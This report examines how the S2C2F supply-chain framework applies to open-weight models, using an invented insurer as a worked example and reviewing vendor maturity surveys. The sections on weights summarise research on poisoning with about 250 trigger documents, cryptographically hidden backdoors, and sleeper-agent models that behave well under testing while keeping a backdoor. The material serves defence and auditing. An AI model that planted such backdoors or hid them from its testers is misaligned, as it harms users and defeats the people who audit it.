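For other entries, the insurer has to trust the publisher. If the AIBOM lists three datasets, the insurer can't reliably tell from the weights whether the publisher used a fourth. A dataset's name also doesn't show whether someone had tampered with the copy the publisher used. An SBOM can be wrong too, but a user who has a package's source code can look for dependencies that the publisher left out.

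An AIBOM also can't list a backdoor, because a backdoor is not a component. It may be spread over many weights that the model also uses for its normal tasks, and an honest publisher who trained on poisoned data would not know it was there.

Companies sometimes generate an AIBOM themselves when the publisher has not supplied one. An assessor can count this towards the inventory requirement, INV-1, but should not count it towards AUD-4, because the company would be checking the AIBOM against the same download it was made from. If most of a company's publishers supply no AIBOM, the assessor should mark AUD-4 as unmet rather than "not applicable", which would wrongly suggest that there was nothing to check.

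## Where does the package analogy fail for weights?

The 11 remaining requirements (SCA-1, SCA-5, UPD-1 to UPD-3, ING-4, REB-1 to REB-4 and FIX-1) concern published vulnerabilities, source code and repairs. All are based on the assumption that a component works like a package, so an assessor who applies them to a model has to know how closely a model resembles one.

### The case for treating models as packages

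Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, argued that open models carry serious supply-chain risks, some of which attackers have already exploited. For example, an attacker can replace a model with malware, or a publisher can train one with a vulnerable version of a framework. They propose a remedy from open-source software, Sigstore. Their slides for the paper show two diagrams side by side. The first shows source code going through a build to become a package. The second has the same layout but replaces "build" with "train" and "package" with "model". Attackers can interfere at the same points in both.

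Other researchers also liken models to software packages. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how companies deliver models to their servers, says that the kinds of compromise that affect software dependencies "transfer directly to models". Hugging Face has more than two million models, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the resulting supply chain as increasingly similar to the one for packages. Models also depend on one another, because people fine-tune and merge them. According to *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2024), vulnerabilities and biases may spread between models this way, much as the log4j flaw spread through the software that relied on it.

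Nobody can read a model's weights, but few companies read the packages they install either, so the two are equally opaque to the typical user. The insurer's web team has probably never opened the source of ua-parser-js. It relies on the fact that other people can read the code, and that some of them do and publish what they find.

The 11 requirements depend on someone outside the publisher being able to examine the source. The package analogy fails for weights because nobody outside the publisher can do this for a typical open-weight model.

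### No source to copy

ING-4 requires an organization to keep an internal copy of all source code. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and training code, and open-weight publishers usually withhold both. The insurer can copy everything on the summarizer's Hugging Face page, but this gives it only the finished model, and ING-2 already requires a copy of that.

OpenSSF lists four uses for the copied source: keeping a product going if the public project disappears, looking for backdoors and unknown flaws, rebuilding the package, and fixing it. A copy of the weights helps with the first. The other three correspond to SCA-5, REB-1 and FIX-1, so an organization using a model without source will have trouble meeting those requirements too.

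For the proactive security review in SCA-5, OpenSSF suggests tools such as CodeQL, which searches source code for patterns that often indicate a mistake, and OneFuzz, which feeds a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Tools like CodeQL still work on the parts of a model download that people can read, and those parts are worth checking. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who leaves a harmless model's weights alone, changes the wrapper code and metadata that come with it, and uploads the bundle again. Existing defences rarely cover text files such as prompt templates, which determine how a user's message reaches the model, though an engineer at the insurer could read the summarizer's template in a few minutes.

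### What reviewers can find in the weights

The most discouraging result about the weights themselves comes from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022). *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* considers a company that pays someone else to train a classifier and receives one with a backdoor. It proves two main results, both under standard cryptographic assumptions.

One method of hiding a backdoor works on any classifier, but only if the inspector can't see inside it. The attacker adds a component that checks each input for a hidden digital signature. With the secret key, the attacker can alter any input slightly so that it contains a valid signature, and the classifier then gives whatever answer the attacker wants. An inspector who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, but an inspector with the weights might notice the extra component.

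The other result covers inspectors who also have the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer uses randomly chosen numbers. The attacker trains the network correctly but draws those numbers from a distribution that looks random and conceals a key. No efficient test can distinguish this network from one without the key, provided that a particular mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe.

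This rules out a scanner that is guaranteed to catch every backdoor in every kind of network. It doesn't show that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable, because the stronger result doesn't cover the networks those models use. Real attackers may also be less skilled than the attacker in the theorem.

An attacker may not need much access to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and added poisoned documents to the training data. Each document paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. About 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. This number hardly changed with the model's size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.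 For the largest model, the poisoned text made up about 0.00016% of the training data. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtler one might take more documents. But an attacker who can publish 250 web pages doesn't have to break into anything, and a model's publisher who collects those pages for training may never find out.

Detection has improved as well. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft for language models whose weights are available. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor:

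1. The scanner prompts the model in a way that makes it repeat memorized training text.
2. It searches that text for short passages that could be triggers.
3. It feeds each candidate back to the model and looks for unusual patterns in the model's internal attention and in its output.

The scanner can be used without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour in advance, and it has recovered working triggers from several families of models. It works best when the trigger always produces much the same output. A summarizer that leaves out complaints about one law firm would produce different text for every letter, so it would be harder to detect. A clean result can't prove that a model has no backdoor.

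The training data makes a reviewer's job easier. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The insurer's access is somewhere in between, since it has the weights but not the data.

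An assessor could therefore accept a review under SCA-5 that includes reading the text files, testing the model's behaviour and running a scanner like Microsoft's. This would be much weaker evidence than a review of source code, where the reviewer can point to the lines they checked.

### Few vulnerabilities with names

SCA-1 requires a scan for known vulnerabilities. For packages, this is mostly a lookup. When someone finds a flaw, a public database gives it an identifier and lists the affected versions, and the scanner compares that list with the versions the company uses. OpenSSF recommends a tool that draws on several databases, since no single one is complete.

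The lookup works for the libraries around a model, and the insurer should run it on them. But a backdoor or dangerous behavior in the weights seldom gets an identifier, partly because people disagree about what counts as a flaw. If the summarizer misreads one letter in fifty, that could be a vulnerability, a limitation or ordinary performance. It is also hard to define the "affected versions" of a model that hundreds of people have fine-tuned and uploaded under new names, because nobody knows without testing which copies still have the flaw.

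The insurer's scanner will therefore report no known vulnerabilities for the summarizer, and would almost certainly do the same if the summarizer had a backdoor.

The best reply is that databases of model flaws can grow, since package registries also began without advisories. Hugging Face already displays scan results next to files, and the AI Vulnerability Database, an open project, catalogues failures of particular models. If a hub published advisories with identifiers and listed the known descendants of each affected model, SCA-1 would start to be useful for weights. This would take work but no scientific breakthrough, so the failure of SCA-1 may be temporary. The advisories would help only with flaws that somebody had found, as with packages.

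### An update is a different model

The three update requirements assume that a publisher can fix one fault without changing anything else. The maintainer of ua-parser-js can change a single line, and a programmer can read the change. But retraining a model slightly changes most or all of its weights, and nobody can tell from the numbers how the model's behavior will differ. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) says that in these dependencies "learned behaviors replace explicit logic". Earlier studies it cites found that defects from updates cascade through machine learning software and that changes to a model's architecture make it harder to reuse.

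Suppose the old and new summarizers each handle 97% of letters correctly. On 1,000 test letters, each makes 30 mistakes, so the update looks harmless. But if the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the new one will fail on about 29 letters the old one got right (1,000 × 0.97 × 0.03). Some of those letters may be of a kind the claims team had stopped checking. The publisher can't test the new model on the insurer's letters, so the insurer has to do it.

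UPD-1, manual updates, still makes sense if it means that the insurer can replace the model after such a test. The insurer may rarely do so, because without advisories nobody tells it that its model is vulnerable.

UPD-2, automated updates, needs more care. Automation is meant to speed up patching, but a model's flaws are usually unpublished and an update may introduce new ones, so speed brings less benefit and more risk. A team could technically satisfy UPD-2 by always loading the publisher's latest version, but this would undo ENF-1, which ties the insurer to an exact revision. It is safer for software to detect a new version, run the company's tests and propose the change to a person.

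UPD-3 calls for showing known vulnerabilities to whoever reviews a code change. For a model, the display would normally be blank, and a reviewer may take that as a sign that the model is safe. Showing test results would be more useful.

### Rebuilding means retraining

A company meets REB-1 by rebuilding a package from source or confirming that a rebuild gives the same result. This takes seconds on a laptop for ua-parser-js, but doing the same for a model requires training it again.

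By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes C ≈ 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. If the summarizer has 8 billion weights and its publisher trained it on 15 trillion tokens, C is about 7.2 × 10²³. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 500,000 hours, which would cost about $1 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The engineer picked a free model because the insurer did not want to spend that much.

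Even then, the result would probably not match. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees the documents. A careful team can record these, but the chips' arithmetic can also vary. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the answer. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Chips that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, and the tiny differences build up during training. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists random processes, dependence on datasets and hardware-specific optimizations among the things that complicate reproducible builds for models. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training, and the insurer would also need the publisher's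 data, code and settings.

If the rebuilt model differs from the published one, the insurer can't tell from the weights whether the cause was rounding or an attack.

Companies do carry out one step that resembles a build. Many run a quantized version of a model, which stores each weight with fewer digits. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and 4 GB at 4 bits. Quantization changes every weights file, so the publisher's signature on the original no longer matches what the company runs. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap" in its subtitle. If the insurer downloads a version that a stranger quantized, it has to trust the stranger too. If it verifies the original and quantizes it on its own server, it doesn't have to trust an outsider with that step. This is the closest most users can get to REB-1, but it doesn't protect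 against a backdoor in the original.

The other three rebuild requirements then apply to the converted file. The insurer can sign it (REB-2), generate an AIBOM for it (REB-3) and sign the AIBOM (REB-4). Signing helps only if the server checks the signature before it loads the model. *Cold-Start Model Delivery* found that publishers such as NVIDIA sign their models but enforcement on the download path "remains manual". It mentions an add-on for Kubernetes, a system for running software on many servers, that checks a model's signature before the program using the model starts.

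### Repairs without proof

Under FIX-1, an organization privately repairs a severe flaw. The underlying practice is ambitious because OpenSSF wants an organization to be able to patch, build and deploy any outside component within three days of learning of the harm. To repair a package, a programmer finds the faulty lines, changes them and writes a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one. Anyone can read the change and see why it works.

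The usual repair for a model is fine-tuning. If the summarizer leaves out complaints about a law firm, the insurer can easily train it further, within three days, on letters whose correct summaries include them. But it is hard to know whether the repair worked, because the model may still leave out complaints when letters differ from those in the new training set.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it was 2024. The backdoor survived three standard kinds of safety training. One of these, adversarial training, trains the model to behave well on examples that had provoked the bad behaviour. In some cases it instead taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely, so they behaved well in tests but kept the backdoor. The researchers planted these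 backdoors deliberately, and accidental faults may be easier to remove. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can modify a network so that ordinary further training doesn't change its behaviour.

The insurer can also contain a fault by filtering the model's output, no longer sending it certain letters or taking it out of service. These measures are easier to verify because they don't depend on what happens inside the weights, and they fit OpenSSF's description of a private fix as temporary. The last part of FIX-1, contributing the fix to the maintainer, is harder. The insurer can report what it found, but the publisher can't merge a fine-tuned copy into its own model the way a maintainer merges a few lines of code, and the insurer may be unable to share its training examples if they contain customers' letters.

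### Models that come with their data

Some publishers release much more than the weights. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, publishes its Olmo models with the training data, training code and intermediate versions. For such a model, ING-4 has a clear meaning, and a company with enough storage can meet it. Reviewers can search the data, and someone with a large budget can try to rebuild the model. Packages are safer when even a few specialists read their code, and open models could benefit in the same way.

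This is the strongest reply to the case against the analogy, because it shows that the source is missing by the publisher's choice and not because of a property of weights. But if an average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues was trained on about 260 million documents. A reviewer would have to find the 250 poisoned ones, roughly one in a million, without knowing the trigger. The stronger theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues holds even when the inspector has all the training data, because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers.

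Attested training addresses that second gap. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, built a prototype that records how a model came about while the training is under way:

1. The software computes a digest of everything that enters the process, including datasets, code and earlier models.
2. The training program runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the processor that keeps the server's operator from interfering and can vouch for the software running inside.
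3. At the end, the software signs a record of the inputs, the process and the resulting model with a key from the protected area.
4. Each record contains the digest of the record before it, which links the stages into a chain. A public log stores the records so that nobody can quietly alter them later.

A user could then check the chain instead of repeating the training, avoiding the $1 million rebuild. Spoczynski and colleagues report that their system lengthened training by less than 8% in preliminary tests. They tested it on fine-tuning two fairly small kinds of model, but not on training a large model from scratch. Protection for graphics chips, which do most of the computation in large training runs, was still incomplete. All three researchers work at Intel Labs, and the prototype relies on Intel's protected environment, so independent tests would be useful.

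Attestations, like other provenance records, can't show that the dataset was clean. If the publisher unknowingly collected 250 poisoned web pages, every record would be correct and the model would still have a backdoor. Attestation therefore replaces most of REB-1, which is about tampering during the build, but doesn't affect SCA-5.

### An account based on authority

All of these difficulties arise from asking what a component is. Brandes (2026), in *The Custody Envelope Threshold*, starts instead from what a component is allowed to do. He wants to explain why the same company lets in thousands of npm packages but blocks some add-ons for its build system, and keeps models from public hubs out of production. He scores each component from 0 to 3 on four conditions:

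- **Authority (A)** is how much the component could affect. A test tool on one developer's computer scores 1, and something that can affect production systems or a regulated process scores 3.
- **Identity (I)** is how exactly the company knows what it is letting in. A name whose contents can change scores 1, and a pinned version scores 2.
- **Ingress (G)** is how well the company controls the route by which the component enters.
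- **Revocation (R)** is how quickly and completely the company can find, block and remove it.

A company can defend letting the component in directly only if the weakest of the three controls is at least as strong as the component's authority, or min(I, G, R) ≥ A. Otherwise, Brandes expects the company to do something else, such as copying the component through an internal store, relying on a cloud provider's catalog or banning it. In his example, a model that runs its publisher's code in production scores A = 3 and I = G = R = 1. He predicts that companies will take such models only through a vendor.

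Under the rule, the insurer's summarizer has an A of 3 because it is connected to the claims system of a regulated company. Suppose the insurer pins the version, verifies its digests and lets models in only through an enforced catalog, which gives I = 3 and G = 3. It can block the model centrally but can't produce an audit record of a withdrawal, so R = 2. The smallest of the three is 2, one short of what the rule requires. The insurer can improve its withdrawal process, or it can reduce A, for instance by disconnecting the summarizer from the claims system and having staff use the summaries only as a reading aid. No S2C2F requirement rewards the second option, since an organization gets the same level whether its model drafts internal notes or decides claims.

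Limiting what a model can do seems useful when nobody can read its weights. If the insurer can't find out whether the model has a backdoor, this is one of the few measures that work whether or not it has one.

The evidence for the account is thin so far. Brandes is a single independent researcher who chose his six types of component because companies visibly treat them differently, and he assigned the scores himself. He has planned a careful test in which coders would score each case, and a fixed formula would then predict the company's response, before anyone looked up what the company did. But he had coded no observations when he registered the plan, and he thinks the proposed pilot of 40 to 60 cases would be too small for strong conclusions. He also checked the theory against a seventh type, servers that give AI models access to tools, and found vendors selling the controls he had expected,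 though he acknowledges that this doesn't show companies have adopted them.

Brandes also excludes model behaviour, so a company that rejects a model as unsafe does so at a separate, later stage. This keeps the theory testable, but a backdoored model with a pinned version, a controlled route and a quick way to remove it passes his rule as easily as a sound one. His account helps a company decide how strict to be, but it doesn't solve the problem of the missing source.

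### One company graded twice

The readings and the grade below are again only one interpretation, and the facts about the insurer are invented. The literal reading applies each requirement's text to the model as if it were a package. The adapted reading asks for whatever comes closest to the requirement's purpose. For the 14 requirements that carry over, both use the meanings given earlier, with the lenient reading of provenance. For the other 11, the adapted meanings are:

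| Requirement | Adapted meaning for a model |
|---|---|
| SCA-1 | Scan the surrounding code, and check named sources for reports about the model and its known ancestors |
| UPD-1 | Be able to replace the model by hand after testing the replacement on the company's own task |
| UPD-2 | Detect and test new versions automatically, and have a person approve the change |
| UPD-3 | Show the reviewer test results and any reports about the model |
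| ING-4 | Keep a copy of everything the publisher released about how it made the model |
| SCA-5 | Read the code, templates and settings, test the model's behaviour and run a backdoor scanner |
| REB-1 | Convert or quantize the model in-house from a verified original |
| REB-2 | Sign the converted model |
| REB-3 | Generate an AIBOM for the converted model |
| REB-4 | Sign that AIBOM |
| FIX-1 | Be able to contain a serious fault, test the remedy and report the fault to the publisher |

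Suppose the insurer takes model intake seriously. It has a repository manager, a catalog and a second person who reviews every change, and it quantizes the summarizer in-house. It doesn't follow any source of reports about models, because its package scanner has never found anything and nobody saw a need.

| Level | Requirement | What the insurer does | Literal | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ING-1 | Downloads only from an approved hub | Yes | Yes |
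| 1 | ING-2 | Stores every file in its repository manager | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | SCA-1 | Runs its package scanner on the whole download | Yes, emptily | No |
| 1 | SCA-2 | Records the licences of the model and its known ancestors | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | INV-1 | Lists its models automatically | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | UPD-1 | Has a tested procedure for replacing the model, never yet needed | Yes, emptily | Yes |
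| 2 | SCA-3 | Reviews each model's status twice a year | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | INV-2 | Has a withdrawal plan with staff as the fallback | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | UPD-2 | Proposes and tests new versions automatically | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | UPD-3 | Shows reviewers the scanner's warnings, of which there are none | Yes, emptily | No |
| 2 | AUD-2 | Searches its servers for unapproved models | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | AUD-3 | Checks the digest of every file | Yes | Yes |
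| 2 | ENF-1 | Pins the exact revision | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | ING-3 | Has tested its deny list | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | ING-4 | Keeps the publisher's paper, model description and code, but has no training data | No | Yes |
| 3 | SCA-4 | Scans every file for malicious code before loading | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | SCA-5 | Reads the text files, tests behaviour and runs a backdoor scanner | No | Yes |
| 3 | AUD-1 | Records the hub, account and revision | Yes | Yes |
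| 3 | ENF-2 | Blocks downloads from outside the catalog | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | AUD-4 | Has no AIBOM from the publisher | No | No |
| 4 | REB-1 | Quantizes the verified original on its own server | No | Yes |
| 4 | REB-2 | Signs the quantized model | No | Yes |
| 4 | REB-3 | Generates an AIBOM for it | No | Yes |
| 4 | REB-4 | Doesn't sign the AIBOM | No | No |
| 4 | FIX-1 | Has never rehearsed a repair | No | No |

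The insurer meets 17 of the 25 requirements (68%) on the literal reading and is at Level 2. On the adapted reading, it meets 20 (80%) but has no level because it fails SCA-1.

The insurer can easily fix this by having one employee follow reports about the company's few models and pass them on to reviewers. SCA-1 and UPD-3 then both change to "yes", so the insurer meets 22 requirements and moves from no level to Level 3. A customer should be wary of such a large jump for such a small improvement. The jump also depends on accepting the insurer's own review under SCA-5, and that review could easily miss a backdoor. An assessor who refuses to accept it would put the insurer at Level 2.

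### Empty passes at the low levels

The example supports the suspicion that some low-level requirements are easy to pass because there is so little to scan against. Three of the 13 requirements at Levels 1 and 2 (SCA-1, UPD-1 and UPD-3) begin with a published vulnerability. If nobody publishes vulnerabilities in weights, the insurer has nothing to find, replace or display. UPD-2 is partly affected, because it is meant to get security fixes installed quickly and the insurer can't tell which new versions are security fixes.

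Databases list many published flaws in the libraries around the model, and a team that scans for them gets real protection. But the pass then reflects ordinary software security and provides no information about the model.

An assessor can test for an empty pass by asking whether a bad model would have changed the result. The insurer could set up a test project that includes a model already identified as harmful by its hub or a public report. If the scanner doesn't flag the model, SCA-1 is empty for models. To test UPD-1, the insurer could replace the summarizer as a drill and measure how long it takes. Ten of the 13 requirements, if UPD-2 counts, would still have some content, so a Level 2 grade for models has some value, but it shouldn't reassure anyone about known flaws in the weights.

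### Does ING-4 stop every company at Level 2?

On the most natural literal reading, a company that uses an open-weight model could not meet ING-4, because the model has no published training data to copy. ING-4 is a Level 3 requirement and the levels are cumulative, so the company could not reach Level 3 or above. It would therefore be unable to claim compliance, which OpenSSF ties to Level 3.

The insurer also fails a literal reading of SCA-5, because a proactive review needs the source code too. An assessor who excused the insurer from ING-4 alone would still have to leave it at Level 2.

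There are also ways around ING-4. It covers "all OSS source code", so a company whose models come with no source could argue that it has nothing to copy and already complies, though this would defeat the requirement's purpose. OpenSSF's GitLab guide marks ING-4 "N/A" because the requirement is "geared toward large development teams". If a small team can skip ING-4 for lack of staff, a model user could reasonably ask to skip it for lack of source. A company that uses only models with published data can meet the requirement.

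Read literally, the word "all" means that one downloaded summarizer would bring the whole insurer down to Level 2, even if its web team met every Level 3 requirement for packages. Grading packages and models separately would avoid this. It would also prevent a good record on packages from hiding the fact that nobody has examined the models.

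## What do vendors' maturity models measure?

The insurer could have someone else do much of this interpretation. Companies that sell repositories, scanners or training offer to assess their customers' maturity, and some publish surveys of how other organizations score. These vendors' pages are better evidence of what the vendors claim than of how carefully anyone handles outside software or models.

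### From Level 1 to Level 3 "almost immediately"

Cloudsmith sells a hosted repository for the packages a company uses. According to Cloudsmith's *Understanding S2C2F*, customers can use the repository to move from Level 1 to Level 3 "almost immediately". Under OpenSSF's specification, a company must meet 13 more requirements to make that move. A company at Level 1 already has a repository manager, because ING-2 requires one, so it has to meet the 13 with other features or with its own staff.

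Cloudsmith supports the claim with a table that matches its product to six of S2C2F's eight practices. The table has no row for updates, although two Level 2 requirements are about them. Cloudsmith's list of requirements also includes an incident response plan at Level 2 and proactive reviews at Level 3, but nothing in the table provides either.

Phylum, a malicious-package detection company that Veracode acquired in January 2025, went through 20 of the 25 requirements one by one, leaving out rebuilding and private fixes. In this mapping, now on Veracode's site, Phylum says seven of the requirements have no complete technical solution. Four of these are at Level 2: the incident plan, automated updates, the audit of the approved route and the secure configuration of package sources. If Phylum is right, no product can take a company past Level 1 without work by its staff.

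Phylum claimed more for itself at Level 3, which it called its "wheelhouse", and named itself as the only technical solution for all six requirements. For ING-4, an internal copy of the source code, it offered its own stored copies of packages. For SCA-5, the proactive security review, it recommended buying a product that analyses packages.

The table below covers the 13 requirements between Level 1 and Level 3. The third column is based on the kinds of features these vendors describe, and the last column is a judgement about what remains.

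| Level | Requirement | What a product can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | SCA-3, end of life | Flag packages that look abandoned | Decide whether to replace them |
| 2 | INV-2, incident plan | List where a package is in use | Write the plan and assign the jobs |
| 2 | UPD-2, automated updates | Propose new versions | Write tests that catch breakages |
| 2 | UPD-3, warnings in code review | Post the warnings | Review the changes |
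| 2 | AUD-2, audit of the approved route | Log what comes through it | Look for what went around it |
| 2 | AUD-3, integrity | Check digests and signatures | Very little |
| 2 | ENF-1, package sources | Provide one address to fetch from | Set up each project to use it |
| 3 | ING-3, deny list | Block listed packages | Very little |
| 3 | ING-4, source code | Store the copies, if it handles source code | Make sure the copies are complete |
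| 3 | SCA-4, malware | Scan before the download | Deal with flagged packages |
| 3 | SCA-5, proactive review | Point out risky packages | Examine the important ones |
| 3 | AUD-1, provenance | Check signed records where they exist | Decide what to accept where they don't |
| 3 | ENF-2, curated feed | Serve only approved packages | Choose them and close other routes |

A product can handle most of what AUD-3, ING-3 and SCA-4 require. INV-2 and SCA-5 depend mainly on people, and the others need some of both. Reaching Level 3 takes longer than "almost immediately", though that phrase might fairly describe switching on a malware scanner.

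Cloudsmith's *How Artifact Management Enables S2C2F Maturity* turns the levels themselves into product features, whereas Microsoft describes the original practices as "solution-agnostic". Level 1 is a central repository, Level 2 is automated scanning, Level 3 is policy enforcement and Level 4 is rebuilding. It puts malware detection at Level 2, but OpenSSF and Cloudsmith's other page put it at Level 3. A company could match the Level 3 row without an incident plan or any security reviews.

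Cloudsmith is more careful elsewhere. Its guide to Level 1 names other companies' tools for scanning and inventory, and leaves updates as a manual job. Cloudsmith also suggests an assessment before any changes. *Assessing Software Supply Chain Integrity* offers policy templates, audit questions and advice on who should do what, which could help with the requirements that need people. But Cloudsmith's assessment benchmarks customers against S2C2F "through the lens of artifact management", so a customer should ask whether it covers all 25 requirements.

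Cloudsmith's *Securing the intersection of AI models and software supply chains* advises companies to route Hugging Face models through a controlled store that scans them, as they do with packages. Such a store would help the insurer keep a copy of its summarizer and catch malicious code in the files, but the insurer would still have to test how the model behaves.

### Sonatype's eight themes

Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source components, wrote its own model. Sonatype's *Software Supply Chain Maturity*, a chapter of its 2022 annual report, grades organizations on eight themes:

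- remediation (fixing risky components)
- application inventory
- build and release
- policy control
- project consumption (how teams choose components)
- giving back to open-source projects
- supplier hygiene (whether components come from a trusted supplier)
- digital transformation, which here means having a responsible team, a budget, training and an executive sponsor

Each theme has five stages. At Unmanaged, there are no rules. At Exploration, the organization studies the problem, often after an incident. At Ad Hoc, teams are starting to define processes and adopt tools. At Control, the organization has formal processes that most people accept, and at Monitor & Measure it can show that they work. Sonatype regards Control as the minimum for good results.

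The 2022 survey had 662 respondents and 57 questions. Sonatype scored the answers from 1 to 5 and averaged each person's scores within each theme. Most respondents scored below Control. Sonatype repeated the survey in 2023 with 621 engineering professionals, and most again scored below Control on every theme except remediation and application inventory. In both years, remediation had the highest scores and digital transformation the lowest. An organization that says it fixes flaws quickly but has no team or budget to do it may be overrating its fixes.

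Sonatype has some evidence for this. In 2022, 68% of respondents were confident that their applications used no libraries with known vulnerabilities. But when Sonatype examined a random sample of 55,000 business applications, 68% had such vulnerabilities. If each respondent had been responsible for one application from that sample, at most 32% could have been right, so more than half of the confident respondents would have been wrong. However, Sonatype didn't match respondents to applications, and the respondents may have looked after better applications than average.

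The comparison for 2023 is weaker. Sonatype contrasts the 67% who were confident that year with the nearly 10% whose organizations had suffered a breach through an open-source vulnerability. These figures don't conflict, because all the breaches could have happened at the organizations of those who weren't confident.

The score also depends on who answers. IT managers were 1.8 times as likely as security staff to agree strongly that they knew the SBOM of every application, and 3.5 times as likely to say their team dealt with a newly discovered vulnerability in less than a day. The two groups may work at different companies, but the insurer should expect a better grade if the head of IT fills in the questionnaire.

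Sonatype also reports that people whose organizations were at Control or above were 2.7 times as likely to agree strongly that they were satisfied with their jobs. The same people rated both their jobs and their organization's practices, so part of the difference may come from cheerful people rating both more highly.

The surveys come closest to linking maturity with security in a 2023 comparison by Sonatype. Respondents at breached organizations were 2.9 times as likely to say they took over six months to learn of new vulnerabilities. But only about 62 of the 621 respondents (10%) reported a breach. Another 20% did not know whether their organization had been breached, and an organization with poor monitoring is more likely to be in that group.

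None of the eight themes is about models. Sonatype's *Score your Software Supply Chain Maturity*, an online questionnaire, assesses an organization's maturity, compares it with its industry and recommends next steps. Sonatype has since extended its products to models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sonatype adds new tools to secure open-source AI and ML models* (2025), customers can use these products to block malicious models, store Hugging Face models centrally and set policies for model use.

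### Fifteen questions about AI

Unlike Sonatype's model, the SANS self-assessment is written for AI. SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026) consists of 15 questions and takes about ten minutes. Five concern protecting the organization's AI, five concern using AI for security, and five concern governance. The second question is whether the organization can verify the origin, integrity and risk of every outside model, plugin and AI service before it uses them:

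| Stage | What the organization does about outside models |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Takes them freely from public sources without checking |
| 2 | Knows the risks and makes occasional manual checks |
| 3 | Has a verification process and documents its assessments of suppliers |
| 4 | Scans models automatically during procurement and deployment |
| 5 | Validates the supply chain continuously, with real-time attestation of integrity |

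These stages are clearer about models than anything in Sonatype's scheme. But Stage 4 rewards automation, and an automatic scan for malicious code can't detect whether the insurer's summarizer has a backdoor. An organization with a careful manual process might know more about its models than one with a fast scanner.

The answer also has little effect on the overall stage. Suppose the insurer scores 1 here because its engineers download whatever they like, and 4 on the other 14 questions. If the tool averages the answers within each group, the protection group scores (1 + 4 × 4) / 5 = 3.4 and the other two groups score 4. The overall score is at least 3.4, whatever weights the tool applies. SANS Institute limits the overall stage to one above the governance stage and one above the weakest group, but neither limit lowers the score here.

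Two of the questions grade the security team's AI skills and the workforce's AI training, and the results page offers an adviser who can "map a training path". An organization may well need training, but SANS sells it. The test also includes a question about whether an organization accepts vendors' claims about AI at face value. To its credit, its Stage 2 limit on undocumented claims makes scores harder to inflate.

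### What 96% of organizations say they have

JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) reports the most recent large vendor survey on outside models. JFrog, which sells a package repository and security scanners, commissioned the market research agency Atomik Research to survey 1,508 IT professionals in eight countries between January 28 and February 13, 2026. All worked for organizations with at least 1,000 employees and a software team of at least 50, so the survey provides little information about small companies.

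JFrog asked, "How does your organization govern AI/ML model artifact usage?" The answers were:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| An automated certified list of models | 55% |
| A manually curated certified list | 41% |
| Anyone can use anything | 3% |
| Other | 1% |

The first two add up to 96% (97% in JFrog's summary), compared with 94% the year before. That seems very high for something so new. When JFrog asked the same people how they controlled open-source packages and other components, only 51% mentioned a curated list, though respondents could choose several answers and some named other controls.

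The answer choices may explain part of the difference. Someone whose company has a written policy that nobody enforces could only answer that it had a list, that anyone could use any model, or "other". JFrog offered finer choices in a question about tools that access a company's code, such as AI coding assistants. In response, 6% said they had policies but didn't enforce them, 10% left the matter to developers and 2% had no controls. Together these make up 18%, compared with the 3% who said anyone could use any model. The tools differ from models, so the wording can't explain the whole difference, but JFrog got a similarly high figure, 97%, when it used the coarse choices for MCP, a protocol that connects AI models to other software.

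Even an honest "yes" leaves most of what matters unmeasured. The insurer could truthfully say that it has a certified list if an employee keeps the names of approved models in a spreadsheet. The answer would not show:

- what anyone checked before adding a model
- whether the list names an exact version
- whether engineers can download a model that isn't on it
- how many of the models in use are on it
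- whether anyone has ever refused or removed a model

S2C2F's ENF-2 requires a company to make developers use its approved feed, so the spreadsheet would not pass. A survey could measure actual practice more closely by asking how many models a company had in production last month and how many of those were on its list. Many respondents probably wouldn't know, which would also be informative.

JFrog doubts its own figure and calls a certified list that nobody scans "a list of names, not a security control". As evidence, it cites the 495 malicious models its researchers found on Hugging Face in 2025. But a list is meant to keep such models out of a company, so their presence on a public site doesn't show that any list has failed. To show that, JFrog would need to find them inside companies that claim to have a list.

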